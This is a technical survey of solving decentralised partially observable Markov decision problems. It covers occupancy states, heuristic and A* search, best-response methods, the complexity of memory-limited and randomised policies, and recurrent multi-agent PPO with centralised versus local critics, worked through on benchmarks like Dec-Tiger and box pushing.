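*$\epsilon$-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), which studies games between two opponents, stresses that in general neither player can access the occupancy state during play. In a team whose members all know the joint policy, an agent could repeat the planner's calculation, but the result would not depend on what that agent observed. The planner uses the occupancy state to choose the agents' rules, but each agent needs its own history, or a summary of it, to follow them.

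Some problems need only a much smaller version of the occupancy state. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) introduced a forerunner of the occupancy state for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations. Agents in those problems can act on their local states and the time step, so the planner needs only a distribution over joint states. For two robots on a grid of 25 squares, this distribution has 625 numbers at every step, instead of growing with the robots' histories.

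### Using what all the agents know

Agents often share some of their information, and a planner can use what they share. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information common to all the agents. At each step the coordinator sends every agent a prescription, which specifies an action for each possible value of that agent's private information.

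Their example has two agents who each act once. Both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can see four combinations of bits, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible policies, which makes $16^2 = 256$ joint policies. A coordinator who sees the shared bit needs only to tell each agent which action to take for each value of its private bit. There are four such prescriptions per agent, or 16 pairs. Solving the problem separately for each value of the shared bit therefore takes $2 \times 16 = 32$ evaluations instead of 256.

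Over many steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state combines the state of the surroundings with the agents' private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are whatever the agents newly share. Nayyar and colleagues call the coordinator's belief about the hidden state the common information state, and prove that an optimal joint policy needs only this belief and each agent's private information. The team does not need a real coordinator, because every agent knows the shared information and the coordinator's strategy and can work out the prescriptions from them. The common information state changes with what happens during a run, unlike the occupancy state, and every agent can keep track of it.

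If the agents in Dec-Tiger tell each other their actions and sounds one step late, each agent's only private information is its latest sound. The common information state then has eight entries, and the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of prescriptions, however long the game lasts. The coordinator still has to solve a POMDP, which can be hard. If the agents instead share nothing and remember everything, the coordinator learns nothing during the run, and the common information state is the occupancy state.

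### Where the exponential cost returns

Without sharing, both the occupancy state and the planner's choices grow quickly. After $t$ observations, each agent has $|O_i|^t$ possible observation histories, so the number of joint decision rules for the next step is the product over the agents of

$$|A_i|^{|O_i|^t}.$$

| Sounds heard in Dec-Tiger | Entries in the occupancy state | Joint decision rules |
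|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 81 |
| 2 | 32 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 128 | 43,046,721 |
| 4 | 512 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The first three numbers in the last column multiply to 4,782,969, the number of joint policies for three steps, so restating the problem as an MDP does not reduce the number of plans. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in games between opponents, where the occupancy state again makes dynamic programming possible but leaves a very large space of decisions.

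The restatement helps because planners can reuse work. If two sequences of rules lead to the same occupancy state, the planner has to solve the rest of the problem only once. It can also reuse work across different occupancy states. For a fixed set of future rules, let $\alpha(s, h_1, h_2)$ be the expected future reward from each combination of state and histories. The value of those rules is the average of $\alpha$ weighted by the occupancy state $\xi$, so it is linear in $\xi$. The best value is the largest of these linear functions, so any set of future rules that the planner has already evaluated gives a lower bound on the best value at every other occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues used this property in their solver, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI).

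### Dynamic programming with pruning

An older method, which Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published in 2004, starts from the last step and does not use occupancy states. Karabulut and Braun describe its main operation:

1. Take each agent's list of policies for the remaining steps. With one step left, these are simply its actions.
2. Build every policy that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and then a policy from the list to follow each possible observation.
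3. Calculate the value of each new policy for every combination of state and partners' policies.
4. Remove any policy that the agent could do without, whatever it believed about the state and its partners' policies.
5. Repeat the fourth step for all agents until nothing more can go, since removing one agent's policy may make another agent's policy unnecessary.

A linear program can carry out the test in the fourth step. The test has to cover uncertain beliefs as well as known states. In Dec-Tiger, when its partner listens, an agent that knows where the tiger is gets a higher reward from opening the other door than from listening. But if both positions are equally likely, listening gives a reward of −2, while opening a door gives −46 on average. An agent that kept only the policies that were best in some known state would discard listening.

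Without pruning, each agent's list in Dec-Tiger would grow from 3 policies for one step to more than 14 million for four. Pruning can remove many of them, but the method works backwards without using information about where the team starts. So it keeps policies that would be useful only in situations the team will never reach, and it can run out of memory.

### Multi-agent A* search

A forward search can use the starting distribution. In the multi-agent A* algorithm (MAA*), first published in 2005, each node of the search tree is a joint policy for the first few steps. The algorithm scores a node by adding its exact expected reward so far to an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2012). The simplest estimate assumes that the agents will see the state from then on and act as one MDP agent.

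The algorithm repeatedly takes the node with the highest score and extends it with decision rules for the next step. It stops when the node with the highest score is a complete joint policy. That policy is optimal because its score is its exact value, and even the optimistic estimates for unfinished nodes are no higher.

Two-step Dec-Tiger is small enough to follow by hand. If the agents could see the tiger at the second step, they would earn 20 by opening the treasure door together. The nine joint first actions therefore have these scores:

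| First joint action | Number | Reward | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 18 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 5 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | 4 | −46 | −26 |
| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | −80 |

The algorithm first extends "both listen" and finds that the best complete policy starting this way is worth −4. It still has to extend the two nodes that score 5, since these might lead to a better policy, but it can ignore the other six. Each extension produces 81 joint policies, so the search evaluates $9 + 3 \times 81 = 252$ policy pairs, the number Szer and colleagues report.

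For three steps, the search evaluated 105,228 policy pairs, about 2% of the number of joint policies. For four steps, it evaluated 944,512,102 and took up to several hours. A tighter estimate, which assumes the agents see the state once and then return to acting separately, lowered this only to 879,601,444. Most of the computation comes from the last step, where each node can have more than 43 million extensions.

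Later versions add fewer extensions at once. Small-step multi-agent A* search, which Koops and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses one agent's action for one history at each step. A node in Dec-Tiger then has three extensions, but the tree is much deeper.

### Merging histories without losing value

In 2009, Oliehoek and colleagues showed that a planner can often treat several of an agent's histories as one. If two histories give the agent the same multi-agent belief, the planner can assign them the same actions without making the plan worse.

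When both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened twice, the planner can merge the histories "left, right" and "right, left". This leaves each agent with three histories instead of four and cuts the number of joint rules for the third step from 6,561 to 729. For each partial joint policy, the planner has to check again which histories it can merge, because the probabilities depend on the agents' past actions. Some problems also have few histories that match exactly.

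*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) restricts each agent's memory to its last few observations, usually two or three, which can lose value. The planner then merges these short histories wherever doing so loses no further value. The search also discards unpromising partial policies to stay within a fixed limit, so it always returns a complete joint policy, but not necessarily the best one.

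### Improving one agent at a time

Alternating best responses, the method behind JESP, avoids searching through joint rules. The planner replaces each agent's policy in turn with its best response to the others until no agent can improve the result alone. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, show how this can stop at a suboptimal joint policy. In their example, two agents each choose $a$ or $b$ once, and the team receives the following reward.

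| | Agent 2 chooses $a$ | Agent 2 chooses $b$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent 1 chooses $a$ | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses $b$ | −10 | 6 |

Suppose agent 2 starts with a policy that chooses $a$ 90% of the time. Agent 1 expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so it chooses $a$. Agent 2's best response is then to choose $a$ every time, and the process stops at a reward of 2. If agent 2 had started by choosing $a$ only 10% of the time, agent 1 would have chosen $b$ and the team would have reached 6. The team ends with 2 if the starting probability of $a$ is above 4/7, and with 6 if it is below.

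When both agents choose $a$, they receive a reward of 2. If either switches alone, the reward drops to −10. This is true however large the reward for choosing $b$ together, so Szer and colleagues warn that a solution neither agent can improve alone can be arbitrarily bad.

Sinha and colleagues reduce the problem by temporarily replacing the expected reward with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

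where $X$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is positive. This gives high rewards extra weight. With $\lambda = 1$ and agent 2 still choosing $a$ 90% of the time, agent 1 now values $a$ at about 1.9 and $b$ at about 3.7, so it chooses $b$ and the team reaches 6. The method gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so it ends by maximising the ordinary expected reward. It also mixes each new policy with the old one, which stops agents from abandoning other actions too early.

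In ten-step Dec-Tiger with two memory states per agent, best responses without either change ended at −20, the value of listening at every step. With both changes, they reached 13.76. The best value any method here has found is 15.18, so the changes help greatly but do not guarantee the best joint policy.

Sequential central planning also chooses for one agent at a time, but it still solves the whole team's problem. In Peralez and colleagues' method, the planner chooses agent 1's decision rule for a step and then agent 2's rule for the same step. This loses nothing compared with choosing both rules at once, because the second choice can depend on the first and the agents do not act until planning is over.

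The linear functions described above reduce the computation. Each represents one possible plan for everything the planner has not yet chosen, including the partner's rule for the current step. Given this plan, the planner can choose the best action for each of an agent's histories separately. At the third step of Dec-Tiger, this takes $4 \times 3 = 12$ evaluations per function, while a joint choice may require comparing 6,561 pairs of rules. The computation at each stage is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of functions. But the occupancy state grows exponentially with the horizon, and the planner may need many functions to find the best joint policy.

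### How far solvers get

The table shows results on Dec-Tiger, the box-pushing problem and Mars Rovers, in which rovers coordinate their visits to several sites. The upper bounds are the best that Koops and colleagues list. They obtained several of these bounds by assuming that the agents learn the state every few steps, which can only help the team.

| Source | Benchmark | Horizon | Value found | Upper bound | Time | Guarantee |
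|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Szer and colleagues | Dec-Tiger | 4 | 4.80 | 4.80 | Up to several hours | Optimal |
| Koops and colleagues | Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | At most 30 minutes | None |
| Koops and colleagues | Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 401 seconds | None |
| Koops and colleagues | Mars Rovers | 100 | 234.1 | 265.7 | At most 30 minutes | None |
| Peralez and colleagues | Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 1 hour limit | Near-optimal only in the limit |
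| Peralez and colleagues | Box pushing | 100 | 2,366.2 | 2,453.4 | 1 hour limit | Near-optimal only in the limit |
| Peralez and colleagues | Mars Rovers | 100 | 255.2 | 265.7 | 1 hour limit | Near-optimal only in the limit |

Koops and colleagues report times for three configurations of their solver, and Peralez and colleagues report the best of three runs. "In the limit" means that the second algorithm is certain to come close to the best value if it runs long enough, but an hour may not be enough.

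The box-pushing result is within 1% of the upper bound, and therefore of the optimum. A quicker version of the solver reached 2,431.4 in nine seconds. In Dec-Tiger, a much smaller problem, the gap is 17%. Part of that gap probably comes from the bound, which assumes the agents are told where the tiger is, and knowing this helps them a great deal. Neither solver is better on every benchmark. A long horizon does not by itself make a problem hard; Koops and colleagues' method has handled 2,000 steps on Recycling Robots, in which two robots decide when to collect cans and recharge.

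Adding agents is harder. Peralez and colleagues tested versions of Recycling Robots with up to seven agents and found a joint policy worth 185.5 over ten steps. With simultaneous choices, the same algorithm ran out of time with seven agents even at two steps. But some of the new values are clearly not optimal. In Dec-Tiger with five agents, sequential planning found a policy worth 3.84 over four steps, but its policy for eight steps was worth −5.43. If listening reduces the team's reward by 2 per step, as it does with two agents, following the four-step policy and then listening four times would yield −4.16, which is better than −5.43.

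The largest problems in these experiments have no randomness after the start. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that know the road map but not which roads are blocked. Each robot sees whether nearby roads are open and where the other robots are. When its partners' policies are fixed, a robot faces a POMDP in which every action has a deterministic result, so each observation can only rule out possibilities. The method computes each robot's best response in turn, using a fast solver for such problems.

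With two robots, 25 locations and 14 uncertain roads, the model has more than 10 million states. Each robot receives 500 for reaching its goal and loses reward for the distance it travels. The new method took about 28 minutes and earned an average discounted return of 873, while an earlier best-response method took 69 minutes and earned 531. Multi-agent A* search ran out of memory on a version with about 2,600 states and a horizon of 10. The new method guarantees only that no robot can improve the result by changing its own plan alone, and it does not apply if actions or observations are random.

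Deterministic dynamics also limit the size of the occupancy state. Under a fixed deterministic joint policy, each starting state leads to exactly one joint history. With 14 uncertain roads there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible starting states, so the occupancy state never has more than 16,384 non-zero entries, however long the robots travel. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, a nondeterministic machine can therefore guess actions for only the histories that occur and check them in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. A real planner still has to compare different policies, which lead to different histories.

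## How well agents do with little or no memory

A planner can avoid exponentially long policies by limiting how much each agent remembers, but the best policy with little memory may give the team less reward than the best policy overall. The loss varies a lot between problems and is surprisingly small in some standard benchmarks.

### Ways to limit memory

A general way to limit memory is to use a finite-state controller, which moves between a fixed set of internal nodes as observations arrive. A controller with $2^B$ nodes has $B$ bits of memory. A sliding window is a special case in which the agent keeps only its last few observations.

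Sinha and colleagues use agent states, which work in much the same way. At each step, an agent uses its current observation and stored agent state to choose an action and the next agent state to store. The rule it uses may change with the time step. If there is only one possible agent state, the agent can store no information, so its policy is reactive.

Storing a window of recent observations can waste memory. Suppose an agent sees a sign saying "left" or "right", walks ten steps down a blank corridor, and must then turn the way the sign said. One bit is enough if the agent can choose what to store. A window has to reach back eleven observations, and with three possible observations (left, right and blank) there are $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ windows of that length. A longer corridor would need a longer window, so no fixed length is enough for every problem. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026)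 also gives an example in which a summary that the agent updates is optimal but a window with the same memory budget is not.

A guarantee for windows therefore needs some assumption about how quickly old observations stop mattering. In Dec-Tiger, for example, once an agent has opened a door, earlier sounds give no information about where the tiger is.

### Why shorter policies are easier to plan

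If an agent's policy over $h$ steps uses only the time step, the current observation and one of $m$ memory states, its table has at most $h \times |O_i| \times m$ entries. For 100 steps of Dec-Tiger with two memory states, the table has at most 400 entries, compared with about $10^{30}$ for a policy that uses the whole history.

Such policies are also quick to evaluate. Once the planner has fixed them, the state, the agents' latest observations and their memory states together form a Markov chain. This example has $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ combinations, so a computer updates only 32 probabilities at each step.

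The problem is in NP when the number of agents is fixed, the horizon is shorter than the number of states and the memory limit is modest, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a deterministic joint policy and check it in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, even for reactive policies, because it includes the one-step team problems of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in which agents have nothing to remember.

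Limiting memory also closes the complexity gap between one agent and a team. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the single-agent version is NP-complete too.

Planning stays hard even if the agent ignores its observations. A deterministic open-loop policy for one agent is a list of actions, but finding the best list is NP-complete. To see why, suppose the environment secretly picks one clause of a 3SAT formula. The agent then gives each variable a value in turn, and loses 1 if the clause is false. It is certain to lose nothing only if its values satisfy every clause. The open-loop problem is no harder for a team, because the planner can choose a list of joint actions as if for one blind agent.

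Limiting memory makes an even bigger difference when the horizon is infinite. The general problem is undecidable, but if the agents are restricted to deterministic controllers of a given size, the problem is again in NP, because a machine can guess the controllers and find their discounted value by solving a set of linear equations.

### When forgetful agents should randomise

An agent with no memory or clock can sometimes do better by acting at random. Bernstein and colleagues credit a simple example to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in which an agent moves between two states that look identical. The right action is A in the first state and B in the second. Choosing correctly earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while choosing wrongly loses $R$ and leaves it where it is.

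An agent that always chooses A earns $R$ at most once, then loses $R$ at every step. One that tosses a fair coin at each step averages 0, because it can't get stuck repeating the same mistake.

If the agent knows the time step and its starting state, it can alternate between A and B and earn $R$ at every step. More generally, over a finite horizon, an agent whose policy can depend on the time step gains nothing from randomising. The agent uses each entry of its policy table at most once per run, so with everything else fixed, the expected total is a weighted average of the totals for the possible choices at that entry. The planner can therefore switch to the best choice without lowering the expected total, and can repeat this for every entry of every agent's table.

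Bernstein and colleagues extend the example to two agents. Both must now choose A in the first state and B in the second, and any other joint action loses $R$. If the agents toss separate coins, they pick the right pair a quarter of the time and average $-R/2$ per step. If they both see the same coin, they can both choose A on heads and B on tails, which raises the average to 0.

A source of shared signals like this coin is called a correlation device. It conveys nothing about the state or a partner's observations, so someone could generate the whole sequence of signals in advance and give each agent a copy. The signals can also be deterministic. A device that alternates between two signals acts as a shared clock, which would let these agents earn $R$ at every step from a known starting state.

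Bernstein and colleagues proved that a team can always replace the device that sends random signals with larger controllers, but left open how much larger they need to be. If the horizon is finite and policies can depend on the time step, the agents need neither the device nor extra memory. At least one fixed sequence of signals does as well as the average over random sequences, so the planner can build that sequence into the agents' policies.

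### The complexity of randomised controllers

Randomising can help agents without a clock, but it makes the planning problem harder to classify. The best probabilities may be irrational, so a machine cannot simply guess them and write them down.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, use a construction that can be pictured as an agent locked in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and unable to tell which. Button 1 opens the first room and button 2 opens the second. Each step carries a penalty of 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. An agent that knew the time step could press one button and then the other. Without memory or a clock, it has to choose at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should press button 1 with probability $(11\sqrt{2} - 12)/9$, or about 39.5%.

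With more rooms, deciding whether the agent can keep its expected cost below a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody had shown that the square-root problem is in NP when Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) surveyed this area in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*.

The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Most researchers doubt that it equals NP.

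Randomised controllers fit naturally into ∃ℝ because their unknown probabilities are real numbers and their performance satisfies polynomial equations. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) shows that choosing a Markov chain's unknown transition probabilities so that it reaches a target with at least a given probability is ∃ℝ-complete. This problem is equivalent to choosing a randomised controller of fixed size for a single agent. With a fixed number of teammates, the problem remains in ∃ℝ because multiplying their probabilities together still gives polynomials.

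The table compares these results. The finite-horizon rows assume a horizon shorter than the number of states, and the last column assumes a fixed number of agents.

| Allowed policies | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Limited memory and the time step, finite horizon | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Open-loop, finite horizon | NP-complete | NP-complete |
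| Deterministic controllers of limited size, discounted infinite horizon | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Randomised controllers of fixed size, reaching a target with a given probability | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

More memory does not always make planning harder. Bovy and colleagues consider a single agent that must do as well as possible in the worst of several environments. Randomising can help even if the agent knows the time step, and finding the best reactive policy is ∃ℝ-complete. But if the agent is blind and has at least as many memory states as there are environments, the problem is only NP-complete. Such an agent can pick one of a few complete action lists at random at the start and use its memory to remember which one it picked.

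### Dec-Tiger with one to four memory states

Sinha and colleagues measured how much memory helps in practice by running their planning method with different numbers of memory states per agent. The last column of the table below gives the best value that the history-based solvers found.

| Benchmark | Horizon | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | History-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
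| Dec-Tiger | 20 | −31.8 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | −80.9 | 54.1 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 81.0 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 | 170.9 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,228.6 | 2,352.2 | 2,410.7 | 2,421.3 | 2,433.5 |
| Mars Rovers | 100 | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | Not tested | 255.2 |

The one-state policies are reactive, because they use the current observation as well as the time step, although Sinha and colleagues call them open-loop. Knowing the time step is a form of memory. A controller without a clock would need a separate node for every combination of memory state and time step, so a one-state policy for 100 steps corresponds to a clockless controller with 100 nodes.

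An agent with four memory states can always ignore one of them, so the best achievable value cannot fall as memory grows. Yet in Dec-Tiger, the four-state values at horizons 20 and 50 are lower than the three-state ones, because the method can stop at a local optimum. The values are therefore lower bounds on the best value achievable with each amount of memory. The history-based solvers can also miss the optimum. At horizon 20, the three-state policy beats their best result, even though every three-state policy is also a history-based one.

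Some of these lower bounds are far from tight. The best three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, worth 5.19 on average, needs only two memory states, because each agent only has to remember its first sound. The agents can repeat the plan because the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start of each round. If they repeat it 33 times and listen once more, they earn 169.3 over 100 steps, which is 49 more than the two-state policy in the table and only 1.6 less than the best history-based one. The rise from 120.3 to 152.0 as memory grows is therefore due more to the difficulty of the search than to a need for extra memory.

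The one-state result can also be improved by hand. Suppose both agents listen at every odd step. At step 2, each opens the left door if it has just heard "right", and otherwise listens. The doors stay shut only if both agents heard "left", and then the tiger is probably on the left. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random. After step 2, the tiger is on the left in 67.5% of all runs.

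At step 4, the agents use the mirror image of the rule, opening the right door if they have just heard "left". Their expected reward for that step is 2.07, compared with −5.81 at step 2, because the tiger is now more likely to be on the left. If they alternate between the two rules, they earn −107.8 over 100 steps, better than the −123.0 in the table and much better than the −200 from always listening. The tiger's position preserves some information about what the agents heard, even though they remember nothing.

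The gap between −107.8 and 169.3 is still large, which strongly suggests that memory matters in Dec-Tiger. It does not prove this, because a better reactive policy might exist. Proof would require an upper bound on the value of reactive policies. Showing that memory is unnecessary is simpler, since one good reactive policy is enough.

### Why reactive policies do well in the larger problems

In box pushing, reactive policies reached about 92% of the best value found, and four memory states raised this to 99.5%. In Mars Rovers, reactive policies already reached 99%. Sinha and colleagues list the value of 252.6 for this problem under one memory state in one table and under two in another, but the results for one, two and three states are within 1% of each other.

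The box-pushing robots start on opposite sides of a small grid, facing the centre. Each has a small box beside it that it can push alone, and between them is a large box that they must push together. Pushing the large box earns much more than pushing a small one. A robot sees only what is directly in front of it, which can be empty space, a wall, the other robot, a small box or the large box.

Sinha and colleagues' reactive policy works as follows when every movement succeeds.

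1. Both robots see empty space and move forward.
2. Each sees the other and turns towards the large box.
3. Both see the large box and push it together, which earns the large reward.
4. The environment returns to its starting position, and the robots begin again.

At each stage, a robot can choose its next action from its current observation and the time step, without remembering how it got there. The frequent resets stop old information from building up.

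The policy can also recover from some failures. Suppose the first robot fails to move at step 1. It still sees empty space at step 2, but its rule for that step is to turn left, which leaves it facing its small box. It pushes the small box at step 3, and the environment resets. The team earns less than it would have for the large box, but it can try again. The robot's action depends on the time step as well as what it sees, because it responds to empty space by moving forward at step 1 and by turning left at step 2.

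In Mars Rovers, two rovers explore four sites on a two-by-two grid. Two of the sites need only one rover to take a sample, while the other two need both rovers to drill together. The rovers receive a large penalty for drilling at a sampling site and also lose reward for repeating an experiment.

Each rover sees its own position and whether any rover has already done an experiment there, so it doesn't have to remember which sites the team has finished. The time step helps the rovers coordinate their movements and meet at the drilling sites.

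### What a problem's size says about its difficulty

At horizon 6, the box-pushing problem has about $10^{4703}$ joint policies and Dec-Tiger has about $10^{60}$, yet Dec-Tiger seems to depend far more on memory. Most of the box-pushing policies react differently to histories that the robots have little need to tell apart. If the robots use only the current observation and the time step, the number of joint policies falls to about $2 \times 10^{31}$.

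Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a benchmark partly by how much memory its agents need, and call for harder benchmarks in which memory matters. They also argue that a problem is much easier to solve when its agents need less memory, because there are fewer policies to search.

A smaller search can still be difficult. In box pushing at horizon 100, the search method made a much bigger difference than extra memory. Weaker versions of their method reached at most 771 with two memory states, while the full method reached 2,229 with only one.

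## Recurrent policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement learning agent usually has no description of the problem, so it cannot use Bayes' rule to compute a belief. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards of many episodes, which are complete runs of the task. In a long task it rarely sees the same local history twice, so it cannot learn a separate action for each history.

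Most researchers give the agent a recurrent neural network, which compresses the agent's history into a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. Amato links the spread of this practice to the deep recurrent Q-network, a single-agent method that Hausknecht and Stone published in 2015. After training, the hidden state may hold something like a belief, a step count, or anything else that helped the agent earn reward.

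### One step of a gated recurrent policy

A common design is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014. At step $t$, the network has its old hidden state $m_{t-1}$ and a new input $x_t$, which contains the latest observation and often the agent's own last action. It first computes two gates:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z m_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad g_t = \sigma(W_g x_t + U_g m_{t-1} + b_g).$$

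The function $\sigma$ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The network then computes a candidate for the new hidden state and blends it with the old one:

$$\tilde m_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(g_t \odot m_{t-1}) + b\big), \qquad m_t = (1 - z_t) \odot m_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde m_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The reset gate $g_t$ controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate, and the update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the candidate replaces the old hidden state. A final layer converts $m_t$ into a probability for each action.

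The agent in the corridor must remember a sign for ten blank steps before it turns. One entry of the hidden state could store +1 for "left" and −1 for "right". If the candidate for that entry is 0 whenever the agent sees a blank wall, an update gate of 0.01 at each blank step preserves 90% of the stored value through the corridor, while a gate of 0.3 preserves less than 3%. The learning signal from the turn back to the sign shrinks by roughly the same factor, so a network whose update gates start too high gets only a weak signal to lower them.

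Ideally the network would train on whole episodes, but Amato notes that many implementations use shorter sequences, for example of ten steps. In the corridor, a ten-step sequence never includes both the sign and the turn.

### Independent PPO and multi-agent PPO

Many current methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward the team can still expect. If an action turns out better than the critic expected, training makes that action more likely. The difference is the advantage, which for agent $i$ can be estimated as

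$$A_i = r + \gamma V_i(h_i') - V_i(h_i),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V_i$ is the critic's estimate, and $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the agent's local histories before and after the step.

In three-step Dec-Tiger, if an agent has heard "left" twice and has a cautious partner, an accurate critic estimates the return from opening the right door at 11.06. If the team earns 20, the advantage is 8.94. If the partner opens the other door and the team loses 100, the advantage is −111.06, even though the agent chose correctly. Only the average advantage over many episodes shows whether the action was good.

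Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. The actor maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where "clip" moves $\rho$ to the nearest value in the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 30% and a positive advantage gains nothing from rising above 36%. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from pushing the probability below 24%.

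Independent PPO (IPPO) applies this rule to each agent with a critic that sees only that agent's history. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the same rule for the actors but gives the critic information from the whole team. In both, the agents often share one actor network and learn from one another's experience, though each keeps its own hidden state. Amato therefore counts IPPO with shared networks as a form of centralised training.

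In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that IPPO matched or beat the leading methods that learned a joint value function on this benchmark, known as SMAC, where each agent controls one unit in a battle. They suggest that IPPO may cope well with some of the changes that occur as an agent's partners learn. Amato reports that IPPO and MAPPO usually perform similarly on the standard benchmarks. A version of MAPPO did better when researchers hand-picked the facts its critic would see.

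### What a centralised critic adds

In centralised training with decentralised execution, a simulator can give the critic every agent's history and even the true state during training. At execution, each agent acts without the critic, using only its actor and its own history. Researchers have often assumed that a better-informed critic helps agents learn to cooperate.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that an accurate centralised critic, which sees every agent's history, gives each actor the same expected update as an accurate local critic, which sees only that actor's history. An actor can't respond to what the other agents saw, so its update has to average over what they might have seen. A local critic's estimates already include this averaging, while a centralised critic's estimates are averaged over many updates.

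They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions once.

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent 2: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's three actions have expected rewards of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, and agent 2's have −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore learn to favour their third action. A centralised critic can learn that the top left cell is worth 11, but each actor still averages over its partner's actions. In the experiments, the agents settled on the third action with both kinds of critic, for a reward of 5. Agent 2 could then have raised the reward to 6 by switching while agent 1 stayed put, but the agents were probably trying other actions too rarely to discover this.

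A centralised critic can also increase the variance of individual policy updates. Suppose one agent chooses a breakfast food and the other chooses a drink. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1 and other combinations earn nothing. If the drink is chosen at random, a local critic gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralised critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the actor needs more samples to estimate it. Lyu and colleagues proved that the variance with an accurate centralised critic is never lower than with an accurate local one.

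That proof covers updates weighted by the value of the chosen actions. MAPPO first subtracts the critic's value estimate, which can reverse the comparison. In the Dec-Tiger example, a critic whose input included the partner's two "right" observations would predict a loss of 100. The advantage would then be 0 instead of −111.06, so the update would not penalise the actor's action for bad luck.

Both proofs also assume accurate critics, but real critics lag behind the policies they evaluate. When a partner changes its behaviour, a local critic has to relearn its averages, while a centralised critic can still use the values it has learned for particular combinations of actions. The two kinds of critic performed about equally well on most of the tasks Lyu and colleagues tried, but the centralised one did worse in Dec-Tiger. Its agents stopped listening and both opened the same door at the first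 step, which loses 15 on average.

### A critic that sees only the state

Some well-known methods give the critic the true state and no histories. The state is compact and makes the critic easier to train, but it leaves out what the agents have observed.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup and one agent in a team must say whether it shows heads or tails. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and either answer ends the episode. The agent may first look under the cup, for a reward of −0.6. Looking and then answering earns 0.4, while guessing averages 0, so the agent should look.

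A critic that sees only "heads" or "tails" cannot tell whether the agent has looked yet. If the agent always looks and then answers correctly, half of its actions in each state are looks and half are correct answers. The critic therefore treats a second look as an even chance, and its value $Q$ for looking satisfies

$$Q = -0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}Q + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1,$$

which gives $Q = -0.2$. Since guessing is worth 0, the critic steers the actor away from looking. If the agent looks with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses at random, the same calculation gives $Q = 0.4p - 0.6$. This is negative for every $p$, so the agent ends up never looking.

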